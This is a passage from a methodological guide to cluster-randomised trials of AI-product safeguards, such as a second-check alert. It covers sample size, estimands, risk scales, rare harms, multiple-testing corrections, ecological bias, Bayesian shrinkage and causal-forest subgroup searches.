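*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives typical outcome ICCs of 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered to whole clinical sites or teaching programmes. This range may be a fair guide for a safeguard that consists of a training course, but is less clearly relevant to a content filter. Estimates of ω² are harder to find, and Dong and colleagues call for more empirical studies of it.

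Researchers often assume too little variation between clusters. *Characterisation of between-cluster heterogeneity in malaria cluster randomised trials* (2025) compared the variation that trial designers assumed with the variation observed in the trials. The assumed value was too low in 29 of 40 measurements of prevalence and in 11 of 19 measurements of incidence. About half of the trials had less than 80% power at the start. These trials were designed to detect average effects, with which researchers have far more experience than with differential effects.

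The best source for an estimate of the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is probably the provider's own usage logs from before the rollout, if they record the outcome or something close to it. Medical researchers sometimes collect such data in a baseline phase. *A multicomponent intervention to improve maternal infection outcomes* (2025) reports a trial in Malawi and Uganda that was planned with at least 60 clusters and an assumed ICC of 0.03. The researchers had specified in advance that they would redo this calculation with baseline data, which gave an ICC of 0.02 and more participants per cluster than expected. The trial's committees therefore recommended shortening the intervention from 20 months to 12.

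For novices and experts, the logs can replace most of the formulas. The provider calculates the gap in each organisation over a period as long as the planned trial and takes the variance of these gaps, V, which is ω² plus the chance error from individual users. The smallest difference that a t-test on the gaps can detect with 80% power is then about

2.88 × √(4V/n꜀)

where 2.88 is the multiplier for 38 degrees of freedom. If every team is half novices and ω² is 0.05, V should be about 0.08 and the smallest detectable difference about 0.26.

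An estimate of V from the logs of 40 organisations is imprecise. If the estimate were 0.08, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.054 to 0.13, and the smallest detectable difference could be between 0.21 and 0.33. The provider can narrow the interval by including logs from clients outside the trial, provided they are similar to those in it. It should also plan for a value of V near the top of the interval, particularly if it cannot add organisations later.

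The calculation may show that the trial is too small for some of the planned comparisons. To detect a difference of 0.20 with 80% power, the provider would need roughly the following numbers of organisations, each with 120 users.

| Comparison | Organisations needed |
|---|---|
| Novices and experts, equal gaps | 32 |
| Novices and experts, ω² = 0.05 | 72 |
| Technical and client-facing teams, ρ₁ = 0.15 and equal gaps | 64 |
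| Regulated and unregulated organisations | 208 |
| Average effect | 52 |

Few providers could randomise 208 organisations, and the median trial in the UK review had 44 clusters. With 40 organisations, the provider could reasonably plan a confirmatory test of the difference between novices and experts if it cared only about differences of 0.27 or more. It could also report the estimated difference between sectors with a confidence interval, but a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the safeguard works equally well in both.

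## Choosing which effect to compare across subgroups

The provider can calculate these sample sizes only after choosing which effect to compare. The effect can be an average over users or over organisations, and it can be a difference in percentage points or a ratio of risks. Novices may benefit more than experts by one of these measures and equally by another. The exact quantity that a trial is designed to estimate is called its estimand.

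### Averaging over users or organisations

Suppose a safeguard reduces harm by 2 percentage points in one organisation with 10,000 users and does nothing in 19 organisations with 100 users each. The user-average effect, which counts every user equally, is 10,000 × 2/11,900, or about 1.7 points. The organisation-average effect, which counts every organisation equally, is 2/20, or 0.1 points. Both are correct, and they differ because the one organisation that benefits has most of the users.

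*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) recommends averaging the treatment effect over participants when the outcome matters to individuals, as death does. The average over clusters may also be of interest when the treatment is meant to change how the cluster behaves, such as how often a doctor prescribes antibiotics. By that reasoning, a provider that wants to prevent as much harm as possible should compare user-average effects, and one that wants to know how the safeguard performs at a typical client should compare organisation-average effects.

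Researchers seldom state which average effect they are estimating. In *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026) reviewed 73 trials and found none that described its estimand. For 63% of the trials, they could not work out which average was being estimated. In new guidance, *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state their choice but do not recommend either average.

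The two averages differ when the effect depends on the size of the organisation. This is one kind of informative cluster size. In the other kind, outcomes depend on size but the effect does not, which leaves the two averages equal if the effect is a difference in means or percentages. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* gives a formula that amounts to

user-average effect − organisation-average effect = Cov(size, effect) / average size

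where Cov is the covariance across organisations. Organisation size is then an effect modifier like any other.

The choice of average can also create or remove a difference between novices and experts. Suppose that half of the 40 organisations have 200 users and half have 40, and that each size is split equally between the arms. The second-check alert reduces bad acceptances by ten points in large organisations and by two in small ones, for both novices and experts. Novices make up 58% of users in the large organisations, 10% in the small ones and half of all users.

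Within each organisation, the alert has the same effect on novices and experts. But nearly all the novices work in large organisations, where the alert works well, so the user-average effect is −9.7 points among novices and −7.6 among experts. The organisation-average effect is −6 points in both groups. Without chance error, the usual methods would give the following results.

| Method | δ in points | Average it corresponds to |
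|---|---|---|
| Estimating equations that treat users as independent, equal weight per user | −2.1 | User |
| The same, each user weighted by 1/(users in the organisation) | −4.3 | Neither |
| The same, each user weighted by 1/(users of the same subgroup in the organisation) | 0 | Organisation |
| t-test on the organisations' gaps | 0 | Organisation |
| Mixed model with one random intercept per organisation, outcome ICC of 0.05 | −0.5 | Neither |

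It is easy to arrive at −4.3 by mistake, because weighting by the inverse of cluster size is the standard way to estimate an organisation-average effect for all users together. In a subgroup analysis, this weighting makes a small organisation count 0.9 towards the experts' average and only 0.1 towards the novices'. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* describes the weights in the third row, which correct this.

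The mixed model gives −0.5 because it weights comparisons by their precision. For the average effect, an organisation with n users gets a weight proportional to n/[1 + (n − 1) × ICC]. In the example with one organisation of 10,000 users, these weights give an average effect of 0.12 points with an ICC of 0.05 and 0.69 points with an ICC of 0.001. The estimate depends on how similar colleagues' outcomes are, even though the safeguard has the same effects in both cases. Estimating equations with an "exchangeable" correlation, which assume that the outcomes of any two colleagues are equally correlated, have the same problem. Recruiting more organisations does not remove the bias. Of the 73 trials that Bi and colleagues reviewed, 37 used one of these two methods, and only one of those checked the result with a method that allows for informative cluster size.

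### Estimators that fix the average

An analyst can keep a mixed model and still choose the average. Lee, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Saturation in G*, propose the following procedure for the average effect:

1. Add the organisation's size to the model, along with the product of size and treatment.
2. Use the fitted model to predict every user's outcome with the safeguard and without it.
3. Average the predictions, counting either users or organisations equally, and compare the two averages.

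Lee and colleagues prove that the result of a model fitted with matching weights approaches the chosen average as the number of clusters grows. This holds even if the true relationship between size and effect is not a straight line. Model-robust standardisation is an alternative that starts from any reasonable model and adds back the average prediction error in each arm. A poor model therefore reduces precision but does not bias the estimate in a large trial.

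*The wood and the trees* (2026) warns against abandoning careful statistical modelling in favour of estimands, and suggests modelling the interaction between cluster size and treatment. This is compatible in practice with the estimand approach, since both include that interaction in the model. The older mixed models are unbiased and often more precise when cluster size is uninformative, but a provider with clients of very different sizes can't safely assume that it is.

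*Calibrated Bayesian inference for overall and subgroup-specific causal effects* (Liu, Ohnishi and colleagues, 2026) extends standardisation to subgroups in trials where organisations start using the treatment at different times. In its definition, a cluster with no members of a subgroup gets no weight in that subgroup's cluster average. This is unavoidable, but the averages for two subgroups may then cover different organisations. If the small organisations in the example had no novices, the organisation-average effect would be −10 points for novices, over 20 organisations, and −6 for experts, over all 40. The δ of −4 would come entirely from averaging over different organisations. The provider can avoid this by comparing the subgroups only in organisations that have both, as the t-test on gaps does, but the result then applies only to those organisations.

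No estimator can reliably estimate the user-average effect when one client has most of the users, because that client is in only one arm. The provider should exclude such a client from the target population and report the exclusion.

Real trials show some sign of these differences, though the evidence is weak. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed 17 outcomes from a trial of blood transfusion in six hospitals. The average effects per patient and per hospital differed by more than 10% for five outcomes. On a quality-of-life scale, the effect was 4.15 points per patient and 2.84 per hospital, but the per-patient estimate had a confidence interval from −3.4 to 11.7, so chance could account for the gap. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) re-analysed another trial under different estimands. The smallest odds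 ratio was 1.38, with a p-value of 0.17, and the largest was 1.83, with a p-value of 0.03. Only the larger of these two was statistically significant. The choice matters for AI trials too. In one at 19 universities, the student-level and class-level results differed.

### Differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

Suppose a safeguard reduces the risk of harm from 4% to 2% among novices and from 1% to 0.5% among experts.

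| Measure of the effect | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk difference | −2.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Odds ratio | 0.490 | 0.497 |

The safeguard halves the risk in both groups, so there is no differential effect on the ratio scale, but δ is −1.5 points on the difference scale. In general, if a safeguard multiplies a risk p by r, the risk difference is p(r − 1). Two subgroups with the same r and different starting risks therefore have different risk differences, unless the safeguard has no effect (r = 1). A report that a safeguard "works equally well" in two groups with different starting risks is incomplete without the scale.

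The choice of scale can even change which group has the larger effect. If the alert reduced bad acceptances from 30% to 20% among novices and from 10% to 5% among experts, novices would have the larger reduction in percentage points and experts the larger relative reduction.

The difference scale is usually the right one for a rollout decision, because it gives the number of harms prevented. Switching on the safeguard in the table would prevent harm to 200 of every 10,000 novices and 50 of every 10,000 experts. If the safeguard interrupts both groups equally often, novices are the better group to start with. Risk ratios are more useful for predicting the effect at a client with a different starting risk, but only if there is reason to think the ratio would be the same there. Although the two groups have equal risk ratios, novices still have four times the experts' risk with the safeguard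 on.

An analyst using statistical software can make this choice without noticing. A logistic model tests whether odds ratios are equal across subgroups, and a standard count model tests whether rate ratios are equal. The analyst can still fit such a model and report the effect in percentage points, by predicting each user's risk with and without the safeguard and taking the difference between the two averages.

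Odds ratios have a further drawback, non-collapsibility, which means that the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in every part of it. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* illustrates this with two clusters of 100 people. The treatment raises the share of people with an event from 50% to 90% in one cluster and from 10% to 50% in the other, so the odds ratio is 9.0 in each. Over both clusters together, the share rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of 5.4. The results differ because odds are not proportional to probabilities, so averaging the probabilities before calculating the odds ratio changes the answer. This happens even when there is no problem with the randomisation.

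The odds ratio of 5.4 is a marginal effect, which compares the whole population with and without the treatment. The odds ratio of 9.0 is a conditional, or cluster-specific, effect, which is calculated by making that comparison within each cluster and then averaging. The difference in percentage points is 40 either way.

This can produce a spurious subgroup finding. Suppose the event is catching a planted error and the figures above are for novices. Suppose also that experts in both organisations improve from 30% to 79%, again an odds ratio of 9.0. The cluster-specific odds ratios are the same for novices and experts, but the marginal odds ratios are 5.4 for novices and 9.0 for experts, because novices' starting rates vary between organisations and experts' do not. Mixed-effects logistic models estimate cluster-specific odds ratios, while estimating equations estimate marginal ones. Hyun and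 colleagues point out in *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* that the interaction coefficients from these models are not comparable for yes/no outcomes. Different answers from the two need not mean that one of them has failed.

Thompson, Kahan and Copas (2026), in *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*, suggest that marginal effects suit policy makers and cluster-specific effects suit people who run a single cluster, such as hospital managers. By this reasoning, a provider setting a default for all its clients should compare marginal effects, while a client's administrator should compare cluster-specific effects.

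Thompson and colleagues also simulated trials in which the treatment worked only in clusters of more than 120 people. The true marginal odds ratio was about 0.90 averaged over clusters and 0.85 averaged over individuals. Estimating equations with an exchangeable correlation gave 0.92 to 0.93, which is closer to no effect than either true value.

The provider also needs to decide how to handle organisations that switch the alert off during the trial. Keeping them in the safeguard arm gives the effect of providing the alert, which is what a rollout would deliver. The effect of an alert that nobody switches off is a different estimand, and estimating it takes extra assumptions. Organisations may be more likely to switch off an alert that annoys their experts, so the choice of estimand could affect δ.

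### Rare harms

Serious harms are often too rare for a trial to estimate any of these measures precisely. The table applies the risks of 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% to the 40-organisation trial, with 60 novices and 60 experts in each organisation, and assumes that outcomes are independent.

| Group | Expected number of users harmed | Organisations with nobody harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, safeguard off | 48 | 9% |
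| Novices, safeguard on | 24 | 30% |
| Experts, safeguard off | 12 | 55% |
| Experts, safeguard on | 6 | 74% |

The comparison depends mostly on the 18 experts who come to harm. The standard error of the risk difference δ is about 0.8 points, so the trial has slightly less than an even chance of detecting the true δ of −1.5. Even if the estimated risk ratios for novices and experts were equal, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' ratio divided by the experts' would run from about a third to three. Clustering would usually widen the interval.

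Methods that use logarithms can't directly handle organisations with no events, because the log odds of a zero rate is undefined. Thompson and colleagues describe the usual fix of adding half an event and half a non-event to each cluster. For 60 experts with no events, this turns a rate of 0% into 0.5/61, or 0.8%, which is higher than their true risk with the safeguard on. Most organisations in both arms would get this same value for experts, so the fix would hide much of the safeguard's effect on experts and less of its effect on novices.

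Dropping the organisations with no events is worse, because it removes those where the safeguard may have worked best. Thompson and colleagues instead recommend fitting a model to each cluster's raw proportion, which can handle zeros. However, half of the control group had the outcome in their simulations, so these do not show how well the method works for rare events. A t-test on gaps in percentage points can also use zeros, but with so few events the gaps are far from normally distributed, so the provider should check the result with a randomisation test.

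Count models keep the organisations with no events and use more of the data, because they can include repeat incidents and account for how long each person used the tool. They also change the estimand from the share of users harmed to the number of incidents per month of use, so one user with 20 incidents counts as much as 20 users with one each. A Poisson model would make the standard error too small in that case, as it probably did for hospital days in the PROUD trial. A negative binomial model allows for extra variation between users, but it still cannot estimate a rate ratio for a subgroup with no incidents in the safeguard arm, because the estimated ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The difference in rates is still well defined.

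The provider could get more events by combining serious and minor incidents in a composite outcome, but a composite can show a differential effect that none of its components has. Suppose a safeguard halves minor breaches and has no effect on serious incidents, among both novices and experts. Without the safeguard, 9% of novices have a minor breach and 1% a serious incident, while both figures are 1% for experts. If nobody has both, the safeguard reduces the composite from 10% to 5.5% among novices and from 2% to 1.5% among experts. The risk ratios differ (0.55 and 0.75) only because minor breaches make up more of the novices' total.

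Win statistics rank outcomes by importance instead of adding them up. The analyst compares every treated person with every control on the most serious outcome, and uses a lesser one only to break ties. *Who's Winning?* (2026) shows that the choice between individuals and clusters also arises here, because the analyst can compare pairs of people or pairs of clusters. Ranking helps less when the serious outcome is rare. If 1% of users have a serious incident, about 98% of pairs tie on it, so the result depends almost entirely on the lesser outcome.

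A proxy such as bad acceptances gives much more information per user, but the provider must assume it relates to harm in the same way in both subgroups. In the made-up results, the alert prevents 10 bad acceptances per 100 outputs among novices and 4 among experts. If experts work on more critical systems and each of their mistakes does three times as much damage as a novice's, the alert prevents more damage among experts, and δ on the proxy has the wrong sign. The provider can get some warning of this by counting actual incidents in each subgroup, even when there are too few for a test.

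### Matching the test to the decision

A test of δ = 0 answers only one of the questions a provider might have.

| Question | Hypothesis that the trial must reject |
|---|---|
| Do novices and experts respond differently? | The two effects are equal |
| Does the alert affect anybody? | It has no effect in either subgroup |
| Does it affect both groups? | It has no effect in at least one subgroup |
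| Can the provider rule out serious harm to experts? | It makes experts worse by at least a set margin |
| Is one setting good enough for everybody? | The two effects differ by at least a set margin |

*Sample Size Requirements to Test Subgroup-Specific Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Wang, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for the second and third questions. With two subgroups of equal size, the variance of the effect in each is the variance of the average effect plus a quarter of the variance of δ̂. In the 40-organisation trial, if the gap between novices and experts varies between organisations with an ω² of 0.05, the standard error is about 1.9 points both for the effect on experts and for δ̂. If the true effects were −10 points for novices and −4 for experts, the trial would almost certainly find a significant effect in at least one group, but would have only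 about a 54% chance of finding one in both.

Neither the average effect nor δ shows whether the alert harms experts. A δ of −6 fits effects of −10 and −4, but also −5 and +1, where the alert makes experts do slightly worse. A non-significant effect among experts doesn't rule out harm either, because small trials usually give one. The provider should set the largest harm it would tolerate, say one point, and require the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below it. To pass this test in this trial, the estimate for experts would have to be about −2.2 points or lower. If the alert had no effect on experts, the trial would have only about a 12% chance of passing.

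The same reasoning applies to claims of equal protection. Suppose the trial estimates δ at −3 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The p-value is about 0.12, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.8 to 0.8, which includes both no difference and a benefit almost seven points larger for novices. The provider therefore cannot conclude from this result that the alert protects both groups equally.

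To support that claim, the provider needs an equivalence test. It chooses in advance the largest difference that would not change its decision, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for δ lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the 40-organisation trial, the interval would extend about 3.2 points either side of the estimate, so the trial could rarely establish equivalence within three points, even if the estimate were exactly zero. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when δ is zero, the margin would have to be about 5.7 points, nearly as large as the six-point difference that the alert was supposed to show. With a three-point margin, the same chance would require nearly 140 organisations.

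A very precise trial can show that a difference is both statistically significant and within the equivalence margin. If the gap were the same in every organisation and each of the six teams in an organisation had 200 users instead of 20, for 48,000 users in all, the standard error of δ̂ would be about 0.4 points. An estimate of −1.5 would then be clearly different from zero and clearly within a margin of three points. The provider would know that the alert helps novices more, but not by enough to justify separate settings.

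## Testing many subgroups

A provider rarely stops at one comparison. In the 40-organisation trial, it might ask whether the second-check alert works differently by users' experience, age, seniority and first language, by teams' function, size and remote working, and by organisations' sector, size and country. Suppose the alert works equally well for everybody and the ten tests are independent. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and the chance of at least one false positive is

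1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Real tests overlap, for example because older users tend to be more senior, and this usually makes at least one false positive somewhat less likely. But analysts also add tests by trying other outcomes and scales. Ten modifiers, two outcomes and two scales make 40 tests, which would have an 87% chance of at least one false positive if they were independent.

### Correcting for the number of tests

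A global test asks whether there is any difference at all. *Designing three-level cluster randomized trials to assess treatment effect heterogeneity* describes a Wald test that does this for several modifiers at once:

W = δ̂ᵀV⁻¹δ̂

Here δ̂ is the list of estimated differences and V is their covariance matrix. If the estimates are independent, W is the sum of their squared z statistics. With ten modifiers and many organisations, W exceeds 18.3 in 5% of trials when there are no real differences.

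The global test works best when there are many small differences. If all ten true differences were 1.5 standard errors from zero, the global test would be significant in about 93% of trials. Testing each difference at 0.05/10 = 0.005 (the Bonferroni correction) would find at least one in about 63%. If only one difference were real, at 2.8 standard errors, the global test would be significant in about 42% of trials and the Bonferroni test would find that difference in about 50%. A significant W also does not show which groups differ.

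The cut-off of 18.3 is too low when there are few organisations. If all ten modifiers described users, and the analyst estimated V from the gaps in 40 organisations, the correct cut-off would be about 28.6, and using 18.3 would give a false positive in more than a fifth of trials.

Most providers will want to know which differences are real. Suppose the table lists the five smallest of the ten p-values, and the other five are all above 0.1.

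| p-value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 |
| 0.0055 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | 2 × 0.005 = 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 |
| 0.018 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | 4 × 0.005 = 0.020 |
| 0.040 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 |

The provider would report all five differences without a correction, but only one with the Bonferroni correction. Holm's procedure works down the table and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, so it accepts two. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% however the tests are correlated, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts every row down to and including the last one whose p-value is within its threshold, which gives four differences here. It limits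 the false discovery rate, the average share of reported differences that are false, to 5% if the tests are independent or positively correlated.

Holm's method suits a provider that will change a setting for every group it reports. If the provider is instead choosing candidates for another trial, a false lead results in only some extra follow-up work, so controlling the false discovery rate is more suitable.

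Gatekeeping suits a provider with one question that matters more than the rest. The provider fixes an order, tests each modifier at the full 5%, and stops at the first that is not significant. Suppose the true δ is six points for both experience and sector, and the gap between novices and experts varies between organisations as in the sample-size calculations. The trial has about an 87% chance of finding the difference by experience if the provider tests experience first, but below 40% if sector comes first, because the sector result is usually not significant and the provider stops before testing experience.

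### Novices, or the places where novices work?

Correcting for multiple tests guards only against differences that arise by chance. The provider did not randomise experience, so a real difference between novices and experts may still come from the organisations where novices work rather than from their inexperience.

The analyst can separate these explanations by splitting the modifier into three parts. Let L be 1 for a novice and 0 for an expert, and let pₜ and pₒ be the shares of novices in the user's team and organisation. Then

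L = (L − pₜ) + (pₜ − pₒ) + pₒ

The analyst puts all three parts in the model, each alone and multiplied by the safeguard indicator. This gives three differential effects instead of one:

- δ₁ compares novices with experts in the same team.
- δ₂ compares teams in the same organisation, and is the change in the alert's effect as the share of novices goes from none to all.
- δ₃ makes the same comparison between organisations.

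If only a user's own experience matters, all three are equal. A model with a single δ mixes them together.

The parts can have opposite signs. Suppose novices make up 20% of every team in half of the 40 organisations and 80% of every team in the other half, and each kind of organisation is split equally between the arms. The mostly novice organisations are short-staffed, so people there often dismiss the alert without checking anything.

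| Organisations | Effect on experts | Effect on novices | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% novices | −10 points | −13 points | −10.6 points |
| 80% novices | −1 point | −4 points | −3.4 points |
| All users together | −8.2 points | −5.8 points | −7.0 points |

In every organisation, the alert helps novices three points more than experts, so δ₁ is −3. Between organisations, the average effect shrinks by 7.2 points as the share of novices rises by 60 percentage points, so δ₃ is +12. Comparing all novices with all experts gives +2.4, which falsely makes the alert look more effective for experts. A mixed model with one random intercept per organisation and an outcome ICC of 0.05 would give about −1.9, because it puts less weight on comparisons between organisations. A provider needs δ₁ to choose which colleagues in an organisation should get the alert, and the averages in the last column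 to choose which clients should get it first. It would start with the mostly expert organisations.

Drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups is known as aggregation bias or the ecological fallacy (*Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, 2023). Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*, give an example from a set of stroke trials, where each trial is analogous to an organisation. The treatment was a scheme to send patients home from hospital early with support. In trials where more patients had a carer, the scheme shortened hospital stays by less (p < 0.001). Within trials, however, it shortened stays by 6.6 days more for patients with a carer than for those without (p = 0.077). The usual analysis, which combines both kinds of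 evidence, estimated that the scheme shortened stays by 2.2 days less for patients with a carer (p = 0.39), and would have led a reader to think that carers made no difference.

Fisher and colleagues re-analysed 31 interactions from published reviews. Of these, 16% were significant with the combined method and 6% with the within-trial method. Some of that gap may come from the combined method's extra power and some from bias, but the combined result alone cannot show how much comes from each.

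A cluster-randomised trial estimates the three parts with very different precision. With the correlations from the sample-size section and the same gap in every organisation, the standard errors would be about 1.3 points for δ₁, 4.1 for δ₂ and 7.6 for δ₃. Even a true difference of 15 points between δ₁ and δ₃ would usually be non-significant, so the provider should not merge the parts just because a test finds no significant difference between them. Differences between teams and organisations cannot explain δ₁, but other differences between teammates, such as age, still could.

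### Shrinking estimates from small subgroups

When a provider estimates the alert's effect in many groups, the most extreme results tend to come from the smallest groups, where chance error is largest. A hierarchical Bayesian model corrects for this by treating the groups' true effects as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a group's own estimate is y with standard error s, the model's estimate is

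μ + B(y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²)

A precise estimate has a B near 1 and hardly moves. An imprecise one moves most of the way to the mean. (The formula treats the groups' errors as independent. A full model would also allow for the error they share by working in the same organisations.)

Suppose the average effect is −7 points and the groups' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. One group is large, and another consists of the few users who rely on screen readers.

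| Group | Own estimate (standard error) | B | Shrunken estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | −3.5 (2) | 0.69 | −4.6 | −7.8 to −1.3 |
| Screen-reader users | +5 (6) | 0.20 | −4.6 | −9.9 to 0.7 |

In the raw results, the alert appears to help the first group and harm the second. After shrinkage, the two estimates are the same. If the groups come from the assumed distribution, shrinkage reduces the typical error for a group as small as the screen-reader users from 6 points to 2.7.

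But suppose the alert covers part of the output when a screen reader is running, and its true effect on these users is +5. The shrunken estimate would then average −4.6, with a typical error of 9.7 points, compared with 6 for the unshrunken estimate. Fewer than one trial in 10,000 would produce a shrunken estimate above zero. An effect of +5 lies four standard deviations from the mean, so it is nearly impossible under the model, and almost any sign of harm is put down to chance.

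A heavier-tailed distribution, such as a t distribution, shrinks outlying groups less, but with a standard error of 6 the data would still have little influence. The better protection is to leave a group out of the pooling when there is a specific reason to expect harm, and to report every group's own estimate beside the shrunken one.

### Letting an algorithm find the subgroups

All these methods need a list of modifiers, whereas a causal forest searches for them. It averages the results of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the users into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. If a group is chosen for its large effect, the data used to choose it will overstate that effect, so an "honest" forest uses some of the data to choose the splits and the rest to estimate the effects. Honesty takes a lot of data, so *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple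 Randomized Trials* (2023) left it out of its main simulations. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which forests without honesty did better in a setting like a randomised trial.

In a clustered trial, the forest must sample whole organisations. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, drew whole schools for each tree and predicted a pupil's effect only from trees that had not used that pupil's school. Their data, which workshop organisers had simulated from a real study, covered 10,391 pupils in 76 schools. The programme encouraged pupils to see intelligence as something they could develop. Athey and Wager found no clear differences in its effect (p = 0.29).

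When Athey and Wager ignored the clustering by school, the variance of the estimated effects was 5.82 times as large, and the same test gave very strong evidence that effects differed. The forest had fitted the peculiarities of individual schools. When they tested its predictions on schools left out of the training data, they found no evidence of differences (t = 0.06).

A simple planned comparison did better than the search. The organisers had asked in advance whether the effect depended on how common fixed mindsets were in a school before the intervention, and a t-test on the 76 school-level effects gave p = 0.003. Athey and Wager say this would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. That is true when correcting for the 28 columns of data they gave the forest (threshold 0.05/28 = 0.0018), but not for the ten original characteristics (0.005) or the two the organisers had named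 (0.025). The strength of the evidence depends on how many comparisons the analyst could have made, which a reader can judge only from a plan written beforehand.

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up a few hundred small trees and shrink each one's contribution towards zero. A Bayesian causal forest uses one set of trees for the outcome without treatment and another, more heavily shrunk, for the treatment effect. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (Li, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods in simulated trials with 3,000 people in 10, 30 or 100 clusters. The four Bayesian tree methods were the most accurate overall, and the Bayesian causal forest performed best with 50 or 100 covariates. The 95% intervals from ordinary causal forests contained the true effect too rarely, especially with ten clusters.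 In the most complex scenario, even the Bayesian intervals could be too narrow.

These results are probably optimistic for a safeguard trial. In the simulations, clusters differed only by a random intercept, so the gap between two kinds of people varied across clusters only through measured characteristics. The standard mixed model had high false-positive rates because it left out any other variation in that gap, and a tree model with only a random intercept should have the same weakness. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) mentions software that supports random slopes but uses only a random intercept for cluster trials, as does *A Bayesian machine learning approach to direct and spillover effects* (2026). The software described in *StochTree* (2025) can give each school its own random treatment effect, but this requires treated and untreated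 pupils in the same school, which a cluster-randomised trial does not have.

Li, Harhay and colleagues also applied the Bayesian causal forest to a trial of nurse-led blood-pressure care in 32 Ghanaian health centres. The average effect on diastolic pressure was −1.0, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 1.4. A summary tree split the patients by sex, then split women by schooling and men by smoking. The benefit was largest among women who had been to school. Three other Bayesian tree methods gave nearly the same answer, with correlations above 0.95, so the choice among the four hardly mattered. But all four used the same 641 patients and similar assumptions, so their agreement does not replicate the result. Li, Harhay and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

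The provider could use an algorithm to search for a subgroup in 20 organisations, then test that subgroup in the other 20, with ten organisations from each arm in each half. Each organisation must be kept whole within one half. Testing in only half the organisations reduces power. If the subgroup were as easy to compare as novices and experts, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise from about 5.4 points to 8. Swapping the halves and combining the results would recover some of the lost power. *Machine learning analysis plans for randomised controlled trials* (Watson and Holmes, 2020) gives a formal procedure that splits the data at random while controlling false positives. A cluster trial would have to adapt it by assigning whole organisations to the halves.

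A search can also leave the provider without a usable rule. Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, note that a significant interaction does not always yield a group that doctors can act on, particularly when the modifier is continuous. An administrator who knows that the alert helps less as experience grows still does not know at how many months to switch it off. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, ask researchers running field trials of AI systems to register their search strategy in advance, including which algorithm they will use, if any.

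### When to believe a subgroup claim

Medical researchers have checklists for judging subgroup claims. *Improving uptake of pediatric vaccines through religious conferences and mobile vaccine clinics*, the protocol for a cluster trial in Indonesia, plans to use one called ICEMAN on its exploratory causal forests. For a safeguard trial, these questions matter most:

1. Did the provider name the modifier before seeing any outcomes, and predict which group would benefit more?
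2. Is the interaction significant after correction for every test the provider ran, including those it did not report?
3. Does the test count organisations, not users, as the independent units?
4. For a claim about users, does the difference appear within teams as well as between organisations?
5. If the modifier is continuous, did the provider avoid choosing a cut-off from the data?
6. Has the difference appeared again in organisations that played no part in finding it?

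Replication in a new set of organisations is the strongest check, because it tests the claim regardless of flaws in the first trial. The class-size result from the Bahamas trial was already weak when schools were the unit of analysis. It also was not corrected for the additional comparison by gender, and its cut-off of 25 pupils was based on the trial's own classes.

### A threshold of 0.005 and the risk of missing harm

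*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to specify subgroups in advance, plan for enough statistical power to test the interactions they are interested in, and say so if they lack it. For novel claims about the effects of AI, it sets a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of 0.05, on the grounds that early mistakes in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of as significant or not significant. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

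The stricter threshold greatly reduces the share of false findings when most tested modifiers have no real effect. Suppose one modifier in ten has a real effect and a trial has 80% power to detect it at the 5% level. Of 1,000 such tests, 80 would give true findings and 45 would give false ones, so 36% of the reported differences would be wrong. At 0.005, power falls to 50%, so there would be 50 true findings and about five false ones, and 8% of the reported differences would be wrong. A provider that tests ten modifiers at 0.005 each also keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

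Two of the guidelines' rules of thumb fit clustered trials poorly. The first allows a looser threshold for preregistered samples of more than 1,000 per group, but clustering can reduce each arm of the 40-organisation trial to the equivalent of about 350 unrelated users for estimating the average effect. Under the second, an interaction needs about four times the sample of a main effect. This is right for comparing effects between sectors but can overstate the sample needed to compare novices with experts, as the sample-size calculations showed.

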